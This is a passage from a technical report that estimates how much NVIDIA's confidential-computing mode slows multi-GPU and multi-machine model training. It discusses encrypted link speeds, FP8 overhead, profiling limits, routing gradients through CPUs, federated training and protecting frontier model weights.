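Here s is the slowdown factor of the step and r is the factor by which the exchanges take longer. In the bf16 run, the step grew by 1.85 seconds. At the measured all-reduce speeds, r is 185 / 156, or 1.186. The GPUs must therefore have spent 1.85 / 0.186, or about 9.9 seconds, waiting for exchanges, which is 71% of the 13.95-second step.

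The next table repeats the calculation for each run with several of the measured losses in link speed:

| Loss in link speed | 41B dense, bf16 | 41B dense, FP8 | 43B mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, writes by GPU cores | 59% | 108% | 50% |
| 16%, all-reduce | 71% | 130% | 60% |
| 13%, all-to-all | 91% | 165% | 76% |
| 11%, large transfers (Verma and Drean) | 107% | 195% | 90% |

The share can't exceed 100%, so slower links can't explain the FP8 slowdown, even with the largest loss anyone measured. With the 10% loss that Asad and Grunseid report, slower links couldn't explain the bf16 slowdown either, because the share would have to be 119%.

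The 71% is also hard to reach because the GPUs need time for arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured about 1,570 trillion operations per second for a large bf16 matrix multiplication on a B300. At that speed, the arithmetic in the bf16 step would take about 5.6 seconds, or 40% of the step. That would leave at most 60% for exposed communication, even if the GPUs did nothing else.

Estimating the traffic directly gives a similar answer. A typical dense model of this size has 48 layers and a width of 8,192 numbers per token. With four all-reduces per layer and 280,000 tokens, the GPUs would have to combine about 880 GB of partial results per step. NVIDIA's test program reports two speeds, and the 185 GB/s could be either. One is the size of the data divided by the time, while the other adjusts for the amount each GPU has to send. The all-reduces would take 4.8 seconds by the first definition and 8.3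 by the second. Confidential mode would then add 0.9 or 1.5 seconds, assuming no communication overlaps with arithmetic.

If the program processes 4,096 tokens at a time, it needs about 13,000 all-reduces per step, and the fixed delay of 10 to 15 µs on each one adds another 0.13 to 0.20 seconds. The total extra time is therefore between 1.0 and 1.75 seconds, compared with the 1.85 seconds that Asad and Grunseid measured.

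Communication is thus probably the largest cause of the bf16 slowdown, and under the most favourable assumptions it accounts for nearly all of the slowdown. The exact share is uncertain because these estimates rely on a guess at the model's design and on tests with four GPUs instead of eight.

### The unexplained seconds in the FP8 run

Confidential mode added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step, almost twice as much as to the bf16 step. Asad and Grunseid explain that FP8 shortens the step without reducing the traffic between GPUs, so the traffic takes up a larger share of the step. But the FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step. If the two runs sent the same amount of data, encryption should have added about the same number of seconds to both, and the FP8 step would have taken about 16.4 seconds instead of 18.0.

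Some of the difference could come from lost overlap between computation and communication. Matrix multiplications finish sooner in FP8, which leaves less time for exchanges to run alongside them, so a delay that didn't slow training in bf16 could slow it in FP8. This can't be the only reason, however, because the required share is over 100%.

Kernel launches are another plausible cause. FP8 can represent only a narrow range of values, so the program has to scale each array to fit. This run used delayed scaling, which chooses the scale from the largest values in earlier steps. That requires extra kernels to convert numbers and record the largest values, plus small exchanges between GPUs that share a layer to agree on those values. At 12 to 31 µs each, roughly 50,000 to 140,000 exposed launches would account for the missing 1.6 seconds. Spread over 48 layers and about 68 groups of 4,096 tokens,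 that is 16 to 42 launches per layer and group. The upper end seems high, but the lower end is believable for a poorly tuned FP8 setup.

### Other possible causes

Confidential mode also stops the switches from adding up gradients or partial results. NCCL uses this function by default on systems that support it, according to NVIDIA's documentation, so the unprotected dense runs may have used it. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* reports all-reduce speeds of 479 GB/s when the switches do the addition and 398 GB/s with an ordinary ring, so losing this function would make large all-reduces take about 20% longer.

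This loss may add to the 16% fall or already be part of it, depending on how Asad and Grunseid ran their link test. If the test used the switches with confidential mode off, the 16% already includes the loss. If it didn't, the two effects multiply, and all-reduces take about 43% longer in confidential mode. Communication could then explain the whole slowdown in both dense runs, because exposed communication would need to fill only 31% of the bf16 step and 56% of the FP8 step. Part of the slowdown would come from the missing function instead of from slower encrypted links.

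Addition in the switches can't support the explanation for the mixture-of-experts model, because an all-to-all exchange involves no addition. At the measured all-to-all speeds, the model's GPUs must have waited for exchanges during 76% of each step. The exchanges may include many small messages, for which the fixed delay matters more than the transfer speed. The model's 11% slowdown also fits poorly with the paper's statement, based on inference, that confidential mode slows expert parallelism by "essentially nothing".

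Losing the switches' help might also explain part of the fixed delay. For 64 KiB messages, *Demystifying NVSHMEM* reports 24.0 µs for a ring and 8.8 µs with the switches, a difference of about 15 µs. Protected PCIe also lacks the multicast functions, although Verma and Drean treat their loss as a Blackwell problem. Losing them on both generations would help explain why the delay is so similar on the two. The loss can't be the full explanation, because Asad and Grunseid found nearly the same delay for a write from one GPU to another, which involves no adding.

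NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) describes another loss of overlap. A CUDA feature called programmatic dependent launch lets a kernel start preparing before the previous kernel has finished. In confidential mode, programs that use it still run correctly, but they get the expected overlap only inside CUDA graphs. Asad and Grunseid don't say whether their training runs used this feature.

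Slower GPU memory is an unlikely cause. Yin and Wang found that a memory test on a B300 ran at 2,879 GB/s with confidential mode on and 3,156 GB/s with it off. But if each pass of the test moved 1 GiB, the difference is only about 33 µs per pass, roughly the time confidential mode adds to one launch. Their matrix multiplication was only 0.25% slower with confidential mode on.

### Why profiling hasn't settled the question

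A profiler would normally answer this question quickly by recording when each kernel starts and stops on the GPU, which shows whether the GPU is calculating, waiting for data from another GPU or waiting for the CPU. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still starts in confidential mode, but Asad and Grunseid found that its GPU tracing turns itself off. They could still trace CPU activity, which shows when the program sends commands but not what the GPU is waiting for.

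Without such a trace, the evidence is indirect. GPU utilization was the same in both modes, and the GPUs drew more power with confidential mode off. The equal utilization is some evidence against kernel launches as the main cause. NVIDIA's standard utilization figure measures the share of time when at least one kernel is running, including kernels that are waiting for data from another GPU. If the GPUs had often had no kernel running between launches, utilization should have fallen. But the figure is coarse, and it can't distinguish encrypted transfers from other causes of slower exchanges. The difference in power shows only that the GPUs did less work per second in confidential mode.

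The developer setting that Yang and colleagues used on the H100 offers a way around the restriction. Nertney and Mandakolathur call this setting CC-DevTools mode. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in this mode fails attestation, so it is suitable only for test data. Asad and Grunseid used a debug mode to trace launches during inference and found that it added overhead of its own. They didn't publish a similar trace of a training step.

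### Why the fine-tuning runs lost more

In Verma and Drean's fine-tuning tests, the slowdown factor was 1.22 to 1.27 for full fine-tuning and 1.42 to 1.48 for LoRA, compared with 1.11 to 1.24 for the Megatron runs. Both teams used Intel TDX and the same NVIDIA driver, version 595.71.05, so the driver doesn't explain the difference. Almost everything else differed:

| | Asad and Grunseid | Verma and Drean |
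|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Eight B200s | Eight H200s or eight B300s |
| Training software | Megatron-core 0.19.0 | NeMo AutoModel 0.5.0 |
| Models | 41B dense, 43B mixture-of-experts | Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| How the GPUs share the model | Tensor or expert parallelism | Probably sharded weights |
| Tokens per step | About 280,000 for the dense model (calculated) | Not published |
| Published result | Step time | Loss of median throughput |

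Batch size is the most obvious candidate. NVIDIA's fine-tuning recipes often use small batches, which shorten each step, so a fixed delay slows it by a larger percentage. Confidential mode added 0.24 seconds to the mixture-of-experts step. The same delay would produce the slowdowns Verma and Drean reported for full fine-tuning if their steps took about one second without confidential mode.

Shorter steps don't always slow down more, however. The mixture-of-experts step took less than a sixth as long as the dense one, yet it slowed by a slightly smaller factor. How a program divides the model and overlaps its exchanges can matter as much as the length of the step. Megatron is built for large training runs, while NeMo AutoModel is meant to make fine-tuning existing models easy, so their efficiency may also differ.

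A small software difference can have a large effect. NVIDIA's release notes describe a fault in NCCL 2.26.2 that slowed programs by up to 10% in Protected PCIe mode, almost as much as the total slowdown of the mixture-of-experts run. Verma and Drean used a later version, 2.28.9, so that fault doesn't explain their results. Asad and Grunseid don't say which version they used.

Leftover state on the GPU can also distort a comparison. Asad and Grunseid found that a confidential GPU sometimes stayed in a bad state after a test, showing full utilization but lower throughput. In one early run, this made a 2% loss look like 16%, so they restarted the machine before each measurement. Verma and Drean don't mention doing this.

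No experiment has varied these factors separately, so the results don't establish that fine-tuning inherently slows down more than other training, or that Megatron solves the problem. The FP8 run's factor of 1.24 even falls within the range for full fine-tuning. Someone planning a run with large batches could start from 10 to 25% extra time, then replace that figure with one measured in a short test of their own program.

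### Splitting each layer across fewer GPUs

If traffic between GPUs causes much of the slowdown, dividing the model differently should reduce it. For example, tensor parallelism can run within two groups of four GPUs instead of across all eight. Each group splits the layers among its own GPUs, trains on half of the batch, and exchanges gradients with the other group once per step.

For the dense model, with the same assumptions as before, each GPU would send these amounts per step:

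| Tensor parallelism | Partial results | Gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of eight | 1,540 GB | None | 1,540 GB |
| Two groups of four | 660 GB | 20 GB | 680 GB |
| Four groups of two | 220 GB | 60 GB | 280 GB |

Each GPU needs more memory in a smaller group because it holds a larger part of the model. With bf16 weights, that part is about 10 GB in a group of eight, 20 GB in a group of four and 41 GB in a group of two. The groups can split the optimizer state among themselves, so all three arrangements could fit on B200s with 183 GB each, depending on how much memory the activations need.

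Asad and Grunseid tested this idea only for inference. Confidential mode reduced a mixture-of-experts model's throughput by about 3% when they split the model across eight GPUs and by 1.5% across four, and four GPUs still ran at 94% of the speed of eight. Training sends far more data per step, so it could benefit more. Splitting each layer across fewer GPUs often helps on ordinary machines too, so part of any gain would be unrelated to confidential mode.

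### Who has measured this

All the published measurements of multi-GPU confidential training on real hardware come from companies with a commercial interest. Tinfoil and Confidential.ai both have reason to show that the technology is practical, but their reports are still useful because each includes unflattering results and enough numbers to check some of the claims. The erroneous all-reduce percentage understates the slowdown from encryption, but readers can calculate the actual slowdown from the raw speeds beside it.

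Other work from 2026 hasn't filled the gap. NVIDIA's benchmark of an eight-GPU B300 machine reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, but only for inference. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (July 2026) tests two language models on a single GPU and doesn't cover training. Yin and Wang measured neither training nor the effect of encryption on the links between GPUs. A paper that appeared on 27 August 2026 with Daniyal Khan as an additional author has the same title and abstract as Asad and Grunseid's, so it is the same study and not an independent confirmation.

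## Can a confidential training run span several machines?

A confidential training run can span several machines, but network cards can't read GPU memory directly in this mode, as they can in ordinary clusters. Gradients going to another machine have to pass through the CPUs at both ends. By the calculation below, an exchange would take roughly 5 to 30 times as long. There seems to be no published measurement of a confidential training run across several machines. Asad and Grunseid left transfers between machines out of their tests, and Verma and Drean trained on one machine at a time.

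### From GPU memory to the network

Clusters move gradients with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data between the memories of two machines without the operating system handling each message. *The Life of a Token* (2026), an overview of how training clusters communicate, explains that software in the data path can become a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits per second. With GPUDirect RDMA, the network card reads and writes GPU memory directly instead of going through CPU memory, according to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage*. VMware recommends one network card per GPU in eight-GPU servers, so that each GPU has its own path to the network.

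A card that could read GPU memory would see plaintext, and confidential mode treats the card as untrusted. Asad and Grunseid report that the mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA outright. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 call the feature "incompatible with CC" and don't include it among those that a later release might enable. Data for another machine must therefore take a longer route:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the gradients and puts them in a bounce buffer, and the CPU decrypts them into the virtual machine's private memory.
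2. Software in the virtual machine encrypts them again for the network and puts them in another shared buffer, where the network card picks them up.
3. The card in the other machine delivers them to a shared buffer there, and that virtual machine decrypts them.
4. The CPU encrypts them once more for the receiving GPU, which fetches and decrypts them.

Each byte goes through three rounds of encryption and decryption, and CPUs do four of the six operations. According to *CVM-Store*, network software that bypasses the operating system still uses the shared buffers, and it exposes the virtual machine to a possibly malicious device. Asad and Grunseid add that the detour can't use the pinned host memory that fast RDMA transfers normally rely on.

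### Exchanging 140 GB of gradients

The following times are calculations, not measurements. Two machines, each with eight B200 GPUs, together train a model with 70 billion weights. Each machine holds a full copy of the model, spread over its GPUs, and trains on different examples. At two bytes per weight, the gradients take up 140 GB.

The GPUs in each machine first add up their gradients over NVLink, which leaves each GPU with the machine's totals for one eighth of the model, or 17.5 GB. Each GPU then swaps its 17.5 GB with its counterpart in the other machine. The calculation ignores the time spent on NVLink and assumes that all eight GPUs communicate at once, every link runs at full speed, and the stages of the detour overlap perfectly.

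A 400 Gb/s network card carries 50 GB/s in each direction. The detour is limited by the encrypted copies between CPU and GPU, for which Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another:

| Route | Speed per GPU | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, unprotected | 50 GB/s each way | 0.35 s |
| Through the CPUs, both directions at full speed | 10 GB/s each way | 1.75 s |
| Through the CPUs, directions share one core | 10 GB/s in total | 3.5 s |
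| Through the CPUs, directions share one core | 3.5 GB/s in total | 10 s |

The 3.5-second figure is a better guess than 1.75 seconds, because one core has to handle both the 17.5 GB sent and the 17.5 GB received.

Encrypting network traffic adds more CPU work. Each machine encrypts 140 GB and decrypts another 140 GB, which takes about 20 seconds of one core's time at 13.9 GB/s. Software can divide this work among many cores, so it need not be the bottleneck.

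Real software could be much slower than this. At the 10 MB/s that Yin and Wang measured for NCCL without NVLink, the exchange would take 29 minutes. A team planning a run on two machines should measure this path first.

With more machines in a ring, the traffic per GPU grows, but never to more than twice as much. For m machines, each GPU sends

17.5 GB × 2(m − 1) / m

That is 17.5 GB for two machines and 34.7 GB for 125 machines (1,000 GPUs). The detour would take 3.5 seconds with two machines and about 7 seconds with 125.

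### Sending gradients less often

How much the detour slows training depends on how much the GPUs compute between exchanges. The table assumes 500 trillion operations per second on each GPU and no overlap between computing and communication. It excludes all other slowdowns from confidential mode.

| Tokens per GPU between exchanges | Computing | Slowdown factor, 3.5 s exchange | Slowdown factor, 10 s exchange |
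|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.4 s | 1.83 | 3.55 |
| 32,768 | 27.5 s | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| 3.3 million | 46 minutes | 1.001 | 1.003 |

Gradient accumulation is the easiest way to reduce the slowdown. Accumulating eight batches of 4,096 tokens before each exchange lowers the slowdown factor from 1.83 to 1.11, but it also makes the total batch eight times as large.

The last row corresponds to 100 steps of 32,768 tokens without any exchange. In DiLoCo, a method for training over slow connections, each site likewise trains its own copy of the model for many steps with an ordinary optimizer. The sites then average their changes to the weights, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared model. Senghaas (2025) describes how a group used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, on machines around the world, but adds that such efforts could not yet match the scale and efficiency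 of centralized training. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so exchanging less often saves time but may reduce the model's quality.

Koneputugodage's *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* combines DiLoCo with gossip, in which each worker communicates with only a few others. It also splits the exchange into a part that training has to wait for and a part that can run in the background. A confidential run could handle some of the detour in the background in the same way, if the program makes its copies from a separate thread.

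Pipeline parallelism avoids sending gradients for all the weights by giving each machine some of the model's layers. In the example, one machine would hold the first half of the layers and the other the second half. Only the activations at the boundary would cross the network, and their gradients would come back. At 8,192 numbers per token and 524,288 tokens for all 16 GPUs, the transfer is about 8.6 GB in each direction instead of 140 GB. If the eight GPUs in each machine share it equally, the detour takes about 0.2 seconds.

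This traffic grows with the number of tokens, not the number of weights, so the advantage is largest for big models and small batches. However, GPUs sit idle at the start and end of each batch, while the pipeline fills and empties. Splitting individual layers across machines would be the worst choice, since the GPUs would send partial results through the CPUs in every layer.

### Federated training

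In federated training, hospitals or banks train a shared model without pooling their data. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* describes the usual cycle. A server sends the current model to every site, each site trains it on local data and returns the updated weights, and the server combines them into a new model. The sites may exchange weights only once in many training steps, so the slow path through the CPU matters little.

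LoRA shrinks the exchange further because the sites only need to send adapters. At 10 GB/s, a single GPU could copy out the 0.4 GB adapter of a 70-billion-weight model and load the new version in about 0.1 seconds.

Even when training data stays local, shared gradients can expose large parts of it, according to research cited in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*. That is a reason to combine the updates inside a TEE. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes software that does this and can use confidential GPUs, but there seem to be no published measurements of its overhead on those GPUs.

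*GPU Travelling* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents measurements of a prototype that moves the GPU's connection instead of the data. Several data holders, each with a confidential virtual machine, take turns loading data into the same H100. A virtual switch reroutes the GPU's PCIe link, and a modified driver hands over the encryption keys. Without these changes, the GPU would erase its memory whenever it moved to another virtual machine.

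Loading 512 MiB this way was between 4.5 and more than 1,100 times as fast as sending it over an encrypted network connection, depending on the connection's speed. Both methods protect the data, so the ratio doesn't measure the slowdown caused by confidential mode. The design requires every data holder to have a PCIe connection to the GPU, which limits it to one data centre.

### What direct transfers would need

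Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to return once a platform supports TEE-IO for the GPU and the network card together. Several parts have to work at the same time:

- The CPU, the host's software and the operating system in the virtual machine must be able to accept both devices into the trusted area.
- The GPU and the network card must both support TDISP and link encryption.
- Any PCIe switch on the way must pass the encrypted traffic through, as Nertney and Mandakolathur point out for the path between CPU and GPU.
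- The network card must encrypt the data again before they leave the machine, because TEE-IO protects the PCIe link and not the network cable.

The network card would then handle plaintext gradients, so the user would have to trust it and attest its firmware. Today the card handles only ciphertext, so a malicious card can do little more than delay or drop the data.

Fast network encryption already exists, but it doesn't meet all of these requirements. A proposal at the Linux networking conference Netdev covers protecting RDMA with MACsec, a standard for encrypting network links that some cards run in hardware. MACsec usually protects one link at a time, so data can be exposed as plaintext in switches along the way. NVIDIA says its DOCA software can encrypt traffic end to end at up to 800 Gb/s, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, which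 would be fast enough for the 400 Gb/s cards in the example. But if the cloud operator controls the card and its keys, the encryption protects the customer from outsiders but not from the operator.

Every machine also has to prove its identity before it receives a key. In a run on 1,000 GPUs, that means 125 virtual machines, plus each replacement that joins after a failure. In *Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) show that this step can be quick. Their system connects TEEs only after they have attested each other, and set up a 100-machine cluster in under 1.5 seconds. Distributed computing jobs then took 6.1% longer than without encryption.

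That 6.1% shouldn't be applied to training. The system spends about 6 µs on each network packet. Sending 140 GB in 9,000-byte packets takes about 15.6 million packets, or 93 seconds of processing if each one takes the full 6 µs. A machine could split the work among its cores, but a large gradient exchange would still be a heavy load for software, which is another reason to do the encryption in the network card.

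### Vera Rubin and commercial offers

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks extend the boundary from eight GPUs to 72, but it's unclear whether they remove it. NVIDIA describes the rack's protection as covering the "CPU, GPU and NVLink domains", which leaves out the network between racks. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists that network's bandwidth as 1.6 Tb/s, or 200 GB/s, per GPU. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have said whether a network card can read a Rubin GPU's memory directly in confidential mode. A customer who needs several racks would want a clear answer before signing a contract.

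Phala's *Private Training* already advertises training across several machines, with "encrypted gradients across attested H200 nodes", but it gives no speeds and so isn't evidence that large runs are practical. The offer is plausible, since routing data through the CPUs needs no new hardware, and Phala's customers may be fine-tuning models small enough that the delay doesn't matter.

### Protecting the weights of frontier models

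The developers of the most capable models train them on thousands of GPUs, far more than one confidential machine or rack contains.

Sending everything through the CPUs would be a poor solution at this scale. Suppose 1,000 GPUs train the 70-billion-weight model and each processes 4,096 tokens per step, for a total batch of about 4 million tokens. Without protection, a step would take about 4.1 seconds. With a 7-second exchange, it would take 10.4 seconds, or 2.5 times as long. Even if the exchange overlapped perfectly with the computing, the step would take twice as long as an unprotected one with the same overlap. Pipeline parallelism could reduce the slowdown considerably, but nobody has published a test.

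A more promising design would keep the heavy traffic inside each rack and synchronize the racks only occasionally. For a model with a trillion weights, the 16-bit weight changes total 2 TB, or about 28 GB for each of a rack's 72 GPUs. If a Rubin rack's path through the CPU were as slow as a B200's, two racks would need about 5.6 seconds to exchange them. An exchange every hundred steps would add only a small delay. It is unclear whether a frontier developer would accept the effect of infrequent synchronization on the model's quality.

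Adding machines also weakens security. When every machine holds a full copy of the model, an attacker needs to break only one of them to steal all the weights. An operator who extracted an attestation key, as in the attack on DDR5 memory, could also add an unprotected machine to the cluster, and the others would send it the model. Dividing the layers among machines limits what a single one can leak, but an attacker can still target any of the hundreds of machines in a large cluster.

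For now, confidential mode can protect a frontier model's weights while the model is serving users and during fine-tuning that fits on one machine. During large-scale training, the developer still has to rely on guarded buildings, restricted access and control over the cluster's software.
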